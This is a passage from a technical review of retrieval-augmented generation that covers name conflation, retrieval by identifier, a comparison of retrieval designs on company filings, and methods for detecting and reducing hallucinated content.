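The two designs often succeed on different questions. For 13.6% of the questions in MultiHop-RAG, only Microsoft's search around entities led to a correct answer, and for 11.6%, only vector search did. Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining the designs. The first used a language model to classify each question as a matter of fact or of reasoning, then sent factual questions to vector search and reasoning questions to graph retrieval. The second gave the answering model the results of both searches. With Llama 3.1 70B, the first method raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG by 1.1% over the best single design, and the second raised it by 6.4%.

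Running both vector search and graph retrieval uses more tokens than running vector search alone. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG 2 alone used 17.4 million tokens, including those for building its graph, compared with 4.9 million for vector search. HippoRAG 2 scored 0.525 overall, and vector search scored 0.511.

Sorting questions by type also can't prevent unsupported answers. A program can predict from the wording that "Where did Ana Ruiz work before Harbor Bank?" needs facts from two places. But the wording of "Has Ana Ruiz ever been charged with fraud?" is the same whether or not the documents contain the answer, so the system has to check the search results before deciding whether to refuse.

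## People who share a name, and retrieval by identifier

A system that checks its search results before answering can still fail if they contain an answer about someone else with the same name. Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that Llama 2 13B wrote from retrieved passages, in which Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Both dates come from real articles, but neither man died at 33 or 34.

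### How true sentences make a false biography

Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio from 500 ambiguous names on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each name belongs to an average of 4.6 people or other entities with their own articles. For each name, a search fetched five passages, which covered about 2.2 namesakes on average, and a model wrote a biography from them. The passages came with their article titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had enough information to tell the people apart.

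Claim-by-claim checks such as FActScore can't catch this error because they verify each claim alone and accept support from any article. Citation checks have the same weakness.

Chiang and Lee's revised score, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Sort the claims into groups, one for each person a reader would think the text describes.
2. Match each group to the real person who fits it best.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's article only.

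If A is the full list of claims, Aᵢ is one group and Cᵢ is the article for that group, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. Suppose a model writes, "Ana Ruiz is a banker who became Harbor Bank's finance director in 2019. She spent the 2010s at Corvin Laboratories."

| Claim | True of some Ana Ruiz | True of the banker |
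|---|---|---|
| Ruiz is a banker | Yes | Yes |
| She became Harbor Bank's finance director | Yes | Yes |
| She did so in 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| She worked at Corvin Laboratories | Yes | No |
| She spent the 2010s there | Yes | No |

This text scores 100% on FActScore and 60% on D-FActScore. If the model had written that there were two women called Ana Ruiz and described each correctly, both scores would be 100%.

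Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text drew on | People a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person with the same name, while Llama combined them into a single biography. Llama copied sentences accurately, so it scored higher than Tulu on the old score. It scored lower than Tulu on the new score because the sentences it copied came from articles about different people.

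An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims, ranked the models in the same order but gave them higher scores. Llama scored 86.4%, which narrowed the gap between its two scores from 16.4 points to 8.9. An operator who relied on the automatic score would underestimate how often the model mixes people up.

### Five ways to answer an ambiguous question

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested short answers in the same way in *AmbigDocs*. They built 36,098 questions about names shared by several people, places or other things, and gave each model a correct passage about each person, place or thing with that name, up to five. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

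| Answer type | What it contains | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both men, each named with his dates | 7% | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | One man, named, with his dates | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy" and one set of dates | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy" and both sets of dates | 20% | 21% | 13% |
| No answer | No dates | 7% | 3% | 1% |

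Llama 2 7B answered this question by merging two people named Grundy into one who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

All five models merged answers at similar rates, between 19% and 23%, even though some gave far more complete answers than others. The worked examples, which showed how to name each entity separately, reduced merging by 8 points for GPT-4 but by less than 2 points for any other model. Chiang and Lee had also tried worked examples with ambiguous names, without success. Their sample answers described only one of the namesakes, so the models had no example of how to write about two.

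### Newer models

These models are now at least three years old, and newer ones seem much better at telling namesakes apart when the sources contain enough detail. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if two mentions in historical sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, different people had identical names. Given only the names, every model got all five wrong. Given the source text, which included incompatible dates, relatives and political settings, the models told the people apart in every case but one, in which a model abstained.

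Five pairs is a very small sample, and the models were asked directly whether the two in each pair were the same. A model answering a question about Ana Ruiz has to notice the problem unprompted and then act on it, and acting on it may be harder. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognised that a question was ambiguous but seldom asked which meaning the user intended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked at most 2.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku at most 5.4%, though both models date from 2024.

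Software can be designed to separate people who share a name. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects a public figure's writings, first runs a web search and uses a model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool prompts the user to choose a person, or stops if no user is present. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) proposes giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate their answers. The final reply can then include a separate answer for each person named Michael Jordan.

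### A test on company filings

Amin's experiment on US company filings compared three designs on questions where names cause problems. The data covered 167,050 filings from 10,511 companies. The vector index held 508,714 chunks, all from the "risk factors" sections, where companies describe what could go wrong.

- With vector search, the model received the eight chunks closest to the question.
- With database queries, the model wrote a query over tables of companies, people and filings, then answered from the rows.
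- With the graph, the model's query identified the companies, and a fixed query and a text lookup supplied the rest.

All three designs used DeepSeek V4 Flash with the same settings. Amin wrote 20 questions, five of each of four types, asked each design every question three times, and counted every attempt.

A program scored the answers by fixed rules. To pass, an answer had to name every required company, include an expected keyword, name no company on a list of wrong ones, and cite a correct filing if the question had one. The program labelled a failed answer false if it named a company on that list or cited a filing outside the valid set, unless the answer was a refusal.

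| | Vector search | Database queries | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed: one company's risks (of 15) | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Passed: counts across the dataset (of 15) | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Passed: a person's companies and their risks (of 15) | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Passed: subsidiaries that also file reports (of 15) | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| **Passed (of 60)** | 9 | 36 | 50 |
| Labelled correct but uncited | 12 | 10 | 0 |
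| Refused | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Labelled false | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Other failures | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The graph used 520,929 tokens, compared with 144,068 for database queries and 118,185 for vector search.

### Why a search for Moderna found other companies

Amin expected vector search to do well on questions about one company's risks, since each answer is in a single document. One question was what manufacturing and supply-chain risks the drug maker Moderna had disclosed. The eight closest chunks were all about supply-chain risk, but none were about Moderna. They came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA.

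The same question had passed when the index held only one month of filings. That index covered fewer companies, so fewer chunks about supply chains competed for the eight places. Once the store had grown to include risk sections from 5,210 companies, a match on topic outweighed a match on the company's name. Companies mostly call themselves "we" in these sections, so many of Moderna's chunks probably lacked its name, just as Passage B uses "she" instead of Ana Ruiz's name.

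The label "correct but uncited" is doubtful for vector search. All 12 answers with that label were to questions about one company's risks, and the scoring required only the company's name and one keyword. An answer saying that the excerpts contained nothing about Moderna's supply chain might pass. The model could not have learned Moderna's risks from the eight retrieved chunks, which were about other firms.

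### Six false answers from one surname rule

Another question asked for the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where Monica Lozano was an officer or director. With database queries, the model included Mondelez and Ternium, which belong in the records of Mariano Lozano and Santiago Lozano. When asked about William Giles, it listed ten companies. All six answers that the program labelled false had errors of this kind, and they came from four of the five questions about people. Each of those four questions also produced at least one answer that wasn't labelled false, so a test that used each question only once could have missed the problem.

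A better description of the data had made this worse. The tables and the graph both stored company names in lower case without endings such as "Inc.", which Amin's instructions to the model hadn't mentioned. Adding a sentence about this to the instructions for both designs changed the results in three of the four question types. On the questions about people, the database design began answering instead of refusing, and its false answers rose to six, but it still passed none of its 15 attempts.

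Amin concludes that the graph's structure prevents such errors, because it resolves people to identifiers before any text is read. The regulator gives every company and insider a code, and the three Lozanos are separate nodes in the graph. But the published instructions weaken this explanation. The model was instructed to match people by surname in both designs, and the database tables held the same personal codes as the graph. In the graph design, the model's query had to return company codes rather than a personal code. If the model's query had matched every Lozano, the fixed query would have fetched all their companies too.

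The graph's 14 passes out of 15 are still a strong result. They show that this model wrote good queries for these people, but they don't show that the design rules out a mix-up. Matching on the full name would also have separated Monica from Mariano. None of the falsehoods Amin describes involved two people who share a full name, as Ana Ruiz the banker and Ana Ruiz the chemist do.

### Whether the graph made no false statements

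The graph did produce false statements, though Amin reports that it produced no "confident falsehoods". One was the Delaware answer, which also attached a true fact to the wrong thing by giving a single company's 2,415 subsidiaries as the total instead of 62,504.

The scoring didn't label this answer false because counting questions had no set of valid filings, and Delaware wasn't a wrong company. The answer went under "other failures", along with seven more wrong answers to counting questions and one failure on a question about a person. If all nine count as wrong, the graph gave nine wrong answers and the database design gave six.

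Each pass scores 1, each uncited answer scores 0 and each wrong answer scores −λ. The totals are 50 − 9λ for the graph, 36 − 6λ for database queries and 9 for vector search, which gave no answers labelled false. The graph leads until λ reaches about 4.6. Above that, vector search leads because it nearly always refused to answer. On the questions about people alone, the graph scores 14 − λ and neither of the others scores above zero, so the graph is clearly the best choice there. An operator could send counting questions to the database and questions about people to the graph.

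Several features of the test limit what it shows:

- Amin built the graph and wrote the questions. The people were chosen so that no risk section contained their surname, which put them out of reach of vector search, and all but one shared a surname with someone else in the data.
- The encoder was a small one that reads roughly the first 1,000 characters of a text, while the chunks had 1,400. Amin never varied the number of chunks from eight.
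- Each type had only five questions, so one question changes a result by 20 percentage points.
- The regulator supplied the identifiers. Emails, support tickets and most company files have none.

### Linking names to identifiers

Entity linking turns a name in a text into an identifier. The software finds the name, looks up the known people or companies it could refer to, and uses the surrounding text to choose one of them or none. It has to do this for the documents when it builds the index, and again for each question.

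Suppose the operator gives the banker the code P1 and the chemist P2. The software labels Passages A and B with P1, because both come from an article about the banker, and Passage C with P2. The words "of Harbor Bank" link the question to P1. An identifier filter then restricts the vector search to chunks labelled P1. This excludes Passage C, which ranked first with a similarity of 0.99. Passages A and B fill the two places, so the model receives both halves of the answer without a graph.

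Labelling a whole article by its subject solves the problem of identifying "she" with one decision, but it would also put Ruiz's code on a paragraph about her predecessor at the bank.

Language models can do the linking, but they shouldn't write the codes from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes that models wrote for medical terms didn't exist. When the models could look codes up, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet invented one each. A nonexistent code is fairly harmless because the search finds nothing, but a real code for the wrong person retrieves someone else's biography. The same applies to names that a model extracts from the question to use as a filter. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) describes ways to restrict the output to a list of allowed names.

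Even good linking produces errors. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a knowledge base built from a language model's memory, correctly merged entries with the same name in 98% of sampled cases and entries with different names in 91%.

### Whether a filter is as good as a graph

For questions about one known person or company, filtering by identifier should give much the same protection, because the identifier excludes the namesake. Amin thinks filtering the vector search by company code would very likely have fixed the answer to the Moderna question, but didn't test this.

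Other work on company filings supports this indirectly. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) restricted each search to the right company, its latest filing and the relevant section. A correct passage was among the first five results for 76% of 50 questions. Keyword search alone reached 74% and vector search alone 76%, so the ranking method hardly mattered once the filter was applied. However, they didn't run the search without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter helped.

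In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with and without details such as the company and year added to each chunk's text before embedding. With an OpenAI encoder, adding these details raised the share of general questions with a supporting chunk in the first five results from 33% to 55%, and the share of more detailed questions from 32% to 65%. Removing the company and year hurt retrieval more than removing section titles did. This method only makes the right company's chunks more likely to rank highly, whereas a filter removes all the others. The index also held just 25 filings from five companies, far fewer than the store in which Moderna disappeared.

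*LentEx* (2026) filtered legal cases by details such as the parties and jurisdiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers scored 0.199 with ordinary retrieval and 0.603 when Claude 3 Haiku extracted the details.

A filter can fail without warning. Some databases find the closest chunks first and then apply the filter, so if none of those chunks belongs to the right person, the search returns nothing, even though the store has plenty about them. This happened during Amin's preparations, when a filtered search returned none of the eight chunks requested although 164 matched. Amin fixed it with a setting that makes the database keep searching. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, found that the same database software, pgvector, often used an approximate search when an exact one would have missed nothing and taken about as long.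 One person seldom has more than a few hundred chunks, so comparing the question with all of them takes little computation.

A filter also can't find the companies Monica Lozano works with. The software has to use her code to look up her roles, and then use those roles to look up the companies, in a graph or an ordinary table. It can then filter the vector search by the companies' codes.

Every later step must also use the same identifier. In a live trial, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their assistant how NVIDIA's revenue had changed. One component was still reading a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker, so the answer presented AMD's figures as NVIDIA's. The built-in check passed the answer because every number matched the assistant's notes, and nothing compared the company in the notes with the company in the question. The same happened with a question about Alphabet.

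### People without an identifier

The regulator's codes cover companies and their insiders. Well-known people have Wikidata entries, and many researchers have an ORCID, a code they register for themselves. Most private people have no such code in the documents that mention them. An operator can invent codes, as with P1 and P2, but a person or program must still decide which documents belong to which Ana Ruiz. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) described this problem in their companies' own data, where two entries may refer to the same entity or merely have similar names.

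Models can't yet settle the hard cases reliably. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 372 borderline pairs of researchers with the same surname, first initial and at least two shared co-authors. The two models gave the same answer on only 157 pairs (42%), and 96 of those answers were "unsure". Both models judged seven pairs to be the same person with at least 80% confidence. One of those pairs was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have different given names.

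When a name isn't enough to identify someone, their colleagues, employer and city may help, but namesakes can share those too. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who isn't in Wikipedia. To check a biography of the student, software would have to determine whether a LinkedIn profile and a page of publications belong to the same person, perhaps by finding a link from one to the other. Without a link, the pages may not contain enough information to decide.

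The operator then has to risk either conflating two women by joining their records or refusing to answer because one woman's records were kept apart. The threshold for joining records is the same as for answering, so at λ = 3 the software should join two records only when it is more than 75% sure that they describe the same person. The two Kims would have passed that threshold, so it should be much higher for an accusation of a crime. When the system is less sure than the threshold requires, it can keep the records separate and ask the user which Ana Ruiz they mean.

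## Detecting invented content in an answer

An identifier can keep the chemist's passages out of a search about the banker, but the model may still name an employer that no passage mentions. Some systems run a detector that flags statements or single words in the answer as probably invented. Detectors differ in the evidence they use: the retrieved passages, new search results, other answers from the same model, the model's internal activity, or a graph linking the answer to its sources.

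### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of a system's claims are false, 1,000 claims divide up as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 40 of the detector's 135 flags are correct, or about 30%, because only 5% of the claims are false. If 20% of the claims were false, the same detector would raise 240 flags, and 160 of them, or 67%, would be correct.

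In the 5% case, the flags are still useful for deciding which claims a person should check, since only 1.2% of the unflagged claims are false. But software that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than two true claims for each false one.

Recall is the share of false claims that a detector catches (80% here), and precision is the share of its flags that are right (30%). F1 combines them:

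$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The F1 here is 0.43. It would be higher if more of the claims were false, so F1 scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable. AUC doesn't depend on the share of false claims. It is the chance that the detector gives a random false claim a higher risk score than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

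### RAGTruth and its successors

Many developers train and test their detectors on RAGTruth. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave source material to six models and collected 17,790 responses: answers to everyday questions, descriptions of businesses and news summaries. Two people read each response and marked the words that the source didn't support. They sorted these errors into four types:

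- An **evident conflict** plainly contradicts the source. One source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and a model wrote 20 to 32.
- A **subtle conflict** changes the source's meaning, for example by using a more severe word.
- **Evident baseless information** is an added detail that the source doesn't contain.
- **Subtle baseless information** is an added inference or opinion that goes beyond the source.

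The two readers agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of the marked passages. They also marked added details that might be true, so RAGTruth measures faithfulness to the source, not truth.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used 5,767 of the question-answering responses and found that 29.6% contained at least one error. The rate ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Niu and colleagues counted 5,934 responses, 29.1% of them with errors.

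All six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and Llama 2 and Mistral models wrote about 93% of the question-answering responses that contained errors. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of small, old models. Later additions have the same weakness. *LUMINA* (2025) describes one with answers from Llama 3 8B and another, HalluRAG, with answers from Llama 2 and Mistral.

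*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines RAGTruth with five other human-labelled sets. Its October 2026 test has 6,461 examples, including 152 biographies, so it shows how detectors perform on different kinds of text. The text is mostly old. About 41% comes from RAGTruth and 38% from a 2021 study of earlier systems, and GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies. *HalluHard* uses recent models, but it compares the models rather than detectors. Even with web search, hallucination rates averaged 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

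### Checking claims against the retrieved text

The most direct check splits the answer into claims, as FActScore does, and gives each claim and a passage to an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text supports another. It flags any claim that no passage supports. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110–150 words contains 26–41 claims, so checking each against five documents takes 130–205 judgments.

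MiniCheck is a family of small models built to make those judgments cheaply. Its developers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then write versions with one of those sentences missing. Training on both taught the small models to recognize when a document lacked part of the support for a fact. The best of the original models, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost and could check whole sentences without splitting them into claims.

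MiniCheck passes a sentence if any single document supports it, which could cause two errors for Ana Ruiz. "Ana Ruiz of Harbor Bank worked at Northway" is correct, but supporting it takes both Passage A and Passage B, so the checker may flag it if they are separate chunks. "Ana Ruiz worked at Corvin Laboratories" passes because Passage C supports it, but that passage is about Ana Ruiz the chemist. Joining chunks from the same article before the check would fix the first error but not the second.

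Kovács and Recski (2025) trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth to read the question, passages and answer together and give each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. It joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into one flagged phrase. The models can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, and the larger version has 396 million parameters. On RAGTruth's question-answering test, the larger version caught 75% of the answers with errors, and 66% of its flags were right.

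A general language model can also act as a judge, with instructions to quote whatever the passages don't support. This needs no special training but costs a call to a larger model for each answer. Huang and Lane compared the approaches by whether they flagged the right sentences:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions (F1) | Biographies (F1) | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.842 | 0.342 | 0.638 |
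| MiniCheck, a later 7B version | 0.466 | 0.777 | 0.632 |
| PsiloQA | 0.094 | 0.754 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.610 | 0.784 | 0.691 |

LettuceDetect did best on the kind of text it was trained on and worst on biographies. The judge was the most consistent, and letting it reason before answering improved its results.

The biography scores are high partly because the biographies contain so many errors. About 23% of their words were false, so a detector that flags nearly every sentence will often be right. PsiloQA, which was trained on examples that almost all contained errors, flags far too much elsewhere but nearly matched the judge here. On the harder task of marking the exact false words, the judge scored 0.525 on biographies and PsiloQA scored 0.363.

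Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a newer version of LettuceDetect, with 2 billion parameters, on computer code and the output of software tools as well as documents. Its F1 for marking the exact text in error was 0.817 on Wikipedia articles but 0.574 on RAGTruth. A language model had created the Wikipedia errors by replacing a few words in correct answers, under instructions to make each error detectable from the text. Errors that models make unprompted may be harder to find, though RAGTruth's less consistent labels could also lower the score.

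On code, MiniCheck's 7B version had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Half the examples contained errors, so it flagged practically every example.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks each name, number and noun phrase in an answer separately. It scores how well each item matches the most relevant piece of retrieved text in wording, meaning and numbers, then repeats the comparison with that piece removed or the punctuation changed, to see whether the match was a coincidence. A single model trained on these scores marks unsupported items, and it reached an AUC of 0.88 with Llama 2 13B. But a name gets the full wording score whenever it appears in the text, so "Ana Ruiz" would get that score from the passage about the chemist.

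### Disputed labels and unclear instructions

Some apparent detector errors are mistakes in the human labels. Huang and Lane's judge missed 2,524 of 10,066 labelled errors entirely, and GPT-5.4 classified 64% of those misses as labelling mistakes. This is weak evidence because nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the judge.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people settle disputes between model judges and the original labels. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with those labels on 86–89% of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed disputed cases, including 84 in which both models had contradicted the label. The final decision favoured the models in 70 of those 84. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, but the result suggests that scoring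 current judges against the original labels underestimates their accuracy.

A judge's instructions also affect whether it flags additions that are true but not supported by the retrieved text. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 short answers for truth and gave seven judges different prompts. With most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels better when it was prompted to assess truth rather than support, and false alarms made up a smaller share of its errors. Support is often the right standard for RAG, but an operator who wants to know whether an answer is true has to say so in the prompt and supply evidence beyond the retrieved text.

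### Checking against fresh searches

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets that extra evidence by searching. A language model splits the answer into claims, runs searches for each one and checks whether the results support it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can produce dozens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls, which makes the method too slow to check an answer as the model writes it.

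Obeso and colleagues built a similar checker to label training data. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to pick out names, dates, citations and similar details, search the web for each one, and label it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test on 100 passages with planted errors, the checker caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 5% of details were false, about 21% of the flagged details would be false.

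The researchers counted "not enough information" as a hallucination. This is reasonable for famous people but would cause many false alarms about private ones, because a web search might find nothing about the banker Ana Ruiz, or find only the chemist with the same name.

### Comparing several answers from the same model

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time, which is why Kalai and colleagues' safeguard compared two answers. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, measures the disagreement across more answers. The software samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

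$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to meaning i. With a few samples, the share of answers in each group is a simple estimate.

Suppose the search returned only Passage A, and the model gives five answers about where Ruiz worked before:

- "Calder Trust"
- "She worked for Calder Trust"
- "Northway"
- "Eastmere"
- "Corvin Laboratories"

The first two mean the same, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2:

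$$H=-(0.4\ln 0.4+3\times 0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.33$$

The maximum entropy for five answers is ln 5, or about 1.61, so the software should treat any of these employers as a guess. If all five answers were "Northway", the entropy would be 0.

Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it would also be 0 if all five answers were "Corvin Laboratories", even though that is wrong. This could easily happen if the search had returned only Passage C, since the model would read the same misleading passage each time.

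Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes more. The method also works better on short answers. In Obeso and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.91 on trivia questions and 0.72 on long answers. SelfCheckGPT, a related method that samples three extra answers, flagged 58% of the erroneous answers to RAGTruth's questions, but only 35% of the answers it flagged contained errors.

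### Reading the model's internal activity

Obeso and colleagues' main method flags invented names and dates while the model is still writing. As a model produces each token, its layers hold long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a small formula that turns the activations from one late layer into a risk score:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

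They trained the probes on about 25,000 answers, mostly labelled by the search-based checker. A basic probe adds almost no cost, since the model has already computed the activations. A stronger version also trains small add-ons to the model, known as LoRA adapters, which can slightly change what it writes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Method | Long answers: AUC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms | Trivia: AUC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms |
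|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes were much better than semantic entropy on long answers, but if 5% of the content were invented, only about 28% of the stronger probe's flags on those answers would be correct. The search-based checker that labeled the long answers also makes mistakes, so the probes' real accuracy is uncertain. When the researchers used the probe to stop risky answers to SimpleQA questions, reducing errors by a meaningful amount also blocked about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

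To use a probe, an operator needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. The operator could instead run the finished answer through a second, open model and probe that model's activations. Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02–0.04 in AUC when tested on another's text.

The probes target invented details, but many false statements combine real names incorrectly. In the Ana Ruiz example, "Corvin Laboratories" is a real employer, so a probe might not react to it. Obeso and colleagues also did not design the probes to detect contradictions with retrieved text, which Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP addresses more directly. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) proposes combining signals from across the layers instead of reading one.

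### Comparing the answer and its evidence as a graph

Shen's June 2026 study tested whether the pattern of links between an answer and its passages reveals errors. Unlike the detector for graph retrieval that Li and colleagues built, it needs no knowledge graph and no access to the model. The software makes a node for the question, each passage and each answer sentence of more than ten tokens. It links a passage to the question, to an answer sentence or to another passage if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4. It then calculates five measures:

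- Coverage is the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage.
- Support density is the average share of the passages linked to each answer sentence.
- Agreement is the average similarity of linked passages.
- Connectivity is the share of answer sentences that a path connects to the question.
- Isolation is the share of answer sentences with no links, which is simply 1 minus coverage.

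Shen combines four of them into one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{coverage}+\text{density}+\text{connectivity}-\text{isolation}}{3}$$

This method needs only a small embedding model, but it barely worked. A classifier using all five measures had an AUC of 0.556 on RAGTruth questions, and coverage alone did better, at 0.589.

Shen's main finding is that the score's meaning depends on the model. The table shows the average score of supported answers minus the average score of answers with errors. A positive difference means the score works as intended.

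| Model | Links at 0.4 | Links at 0.5 | Links at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 |

At 0.4, the gap is positive for every Llama model and negative for the other three. According to Shen, this is because Llama's errors stray from the wording of the passages, while GPT-4's stay close to it. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard added an unsupported step but got a perfect score of 1.

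That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. The reversal disappears at a threshold of 0.6, where all six gaps are positive. Shen treats 0.4 as the best setting because the split between model families is clearest there, which assumes that the split is real. The GPT-4 result is also based on very few errors, since the test set contained 146 GPT-4 answers and only about six would have been wrong at GPT-4's overall error rate.

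Reversing the score for GPT and Mistral models raised the AUC to 0.669, which Shen takes as a sign that pooling hid useful information. Most of that gain probably comes from separating Llama from the other models. Llama answers were wrong more often, so a program given only whether Llama wrote an answer would reach an AUC of about 0.64. Within each group, Shen's score was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.524 for Llama and 0.509 for the others.

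### False sources, shared names and citations

Checking an answer against the retrieved text can't show that the text itself is false, as it was on the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. A new search could have found the same website, and several sampled answers based on it would probably have agreed with each other. Catching the error requires a source the company doesn't control, such as a phone listing or an official register.

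A checker can miss a conflation of two people when the claim says too little about the person. The chemist's passage supports "She worked at Corvin Laboratories" but not "Harbor Bank's finance director worked at Corvin Laboratories", since it never mentions the bank. Adding the person's job or employer to each claim would therefore expose some mix-ups, but it would also cause false alarms on passages like B that leave those details out. Chiang and Lee designed their score for merged biographies to catch the same error. A checker can also start from the wrong record, as when Rajpurohit and colleagues' assistant accepted AMD's figures as NVIDIA's.

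A citation to a real page supports a claim only if the page contains the claim, refers to the same person or company, and is accurate. A claim checker can verify that the page contains the claim, which the Wikipedia page in James Keene's case allegedly did not. The law firm's article in the Munich case referred to a different person or company, and the Brownsville website was inaccurate.

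## Reducing invented content

Flagging a false claim helps only if someone or something then acts on the flag. An operator can also act before the model writes, by having the system search again or refuse to answer, by changing the model's instructions, or by training it differently. Index repairs and identifier filters still come first, because these methods can't make up for a passage that no search will find. But even a well-built document store lacks some answers, and the system then has to recognise that the answer is missing and say so.

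### Searching again

Corrective retrieval adds a check between the search and the answer. A grading model checks whether the retrieved passages are good enough. If they aren't, the software discards them and searches again, with a reworded query or in a different source such as the web. In iterative retrieval, the model identifies what is missing from the retrieved passages, searches for it, and repeats until it has enough or reaches a limit. With only Passage A, it might search for the earlier career of Harbor Bank's finance director and find Passage B. It might also find the chemist, and each extra search increases that risk.

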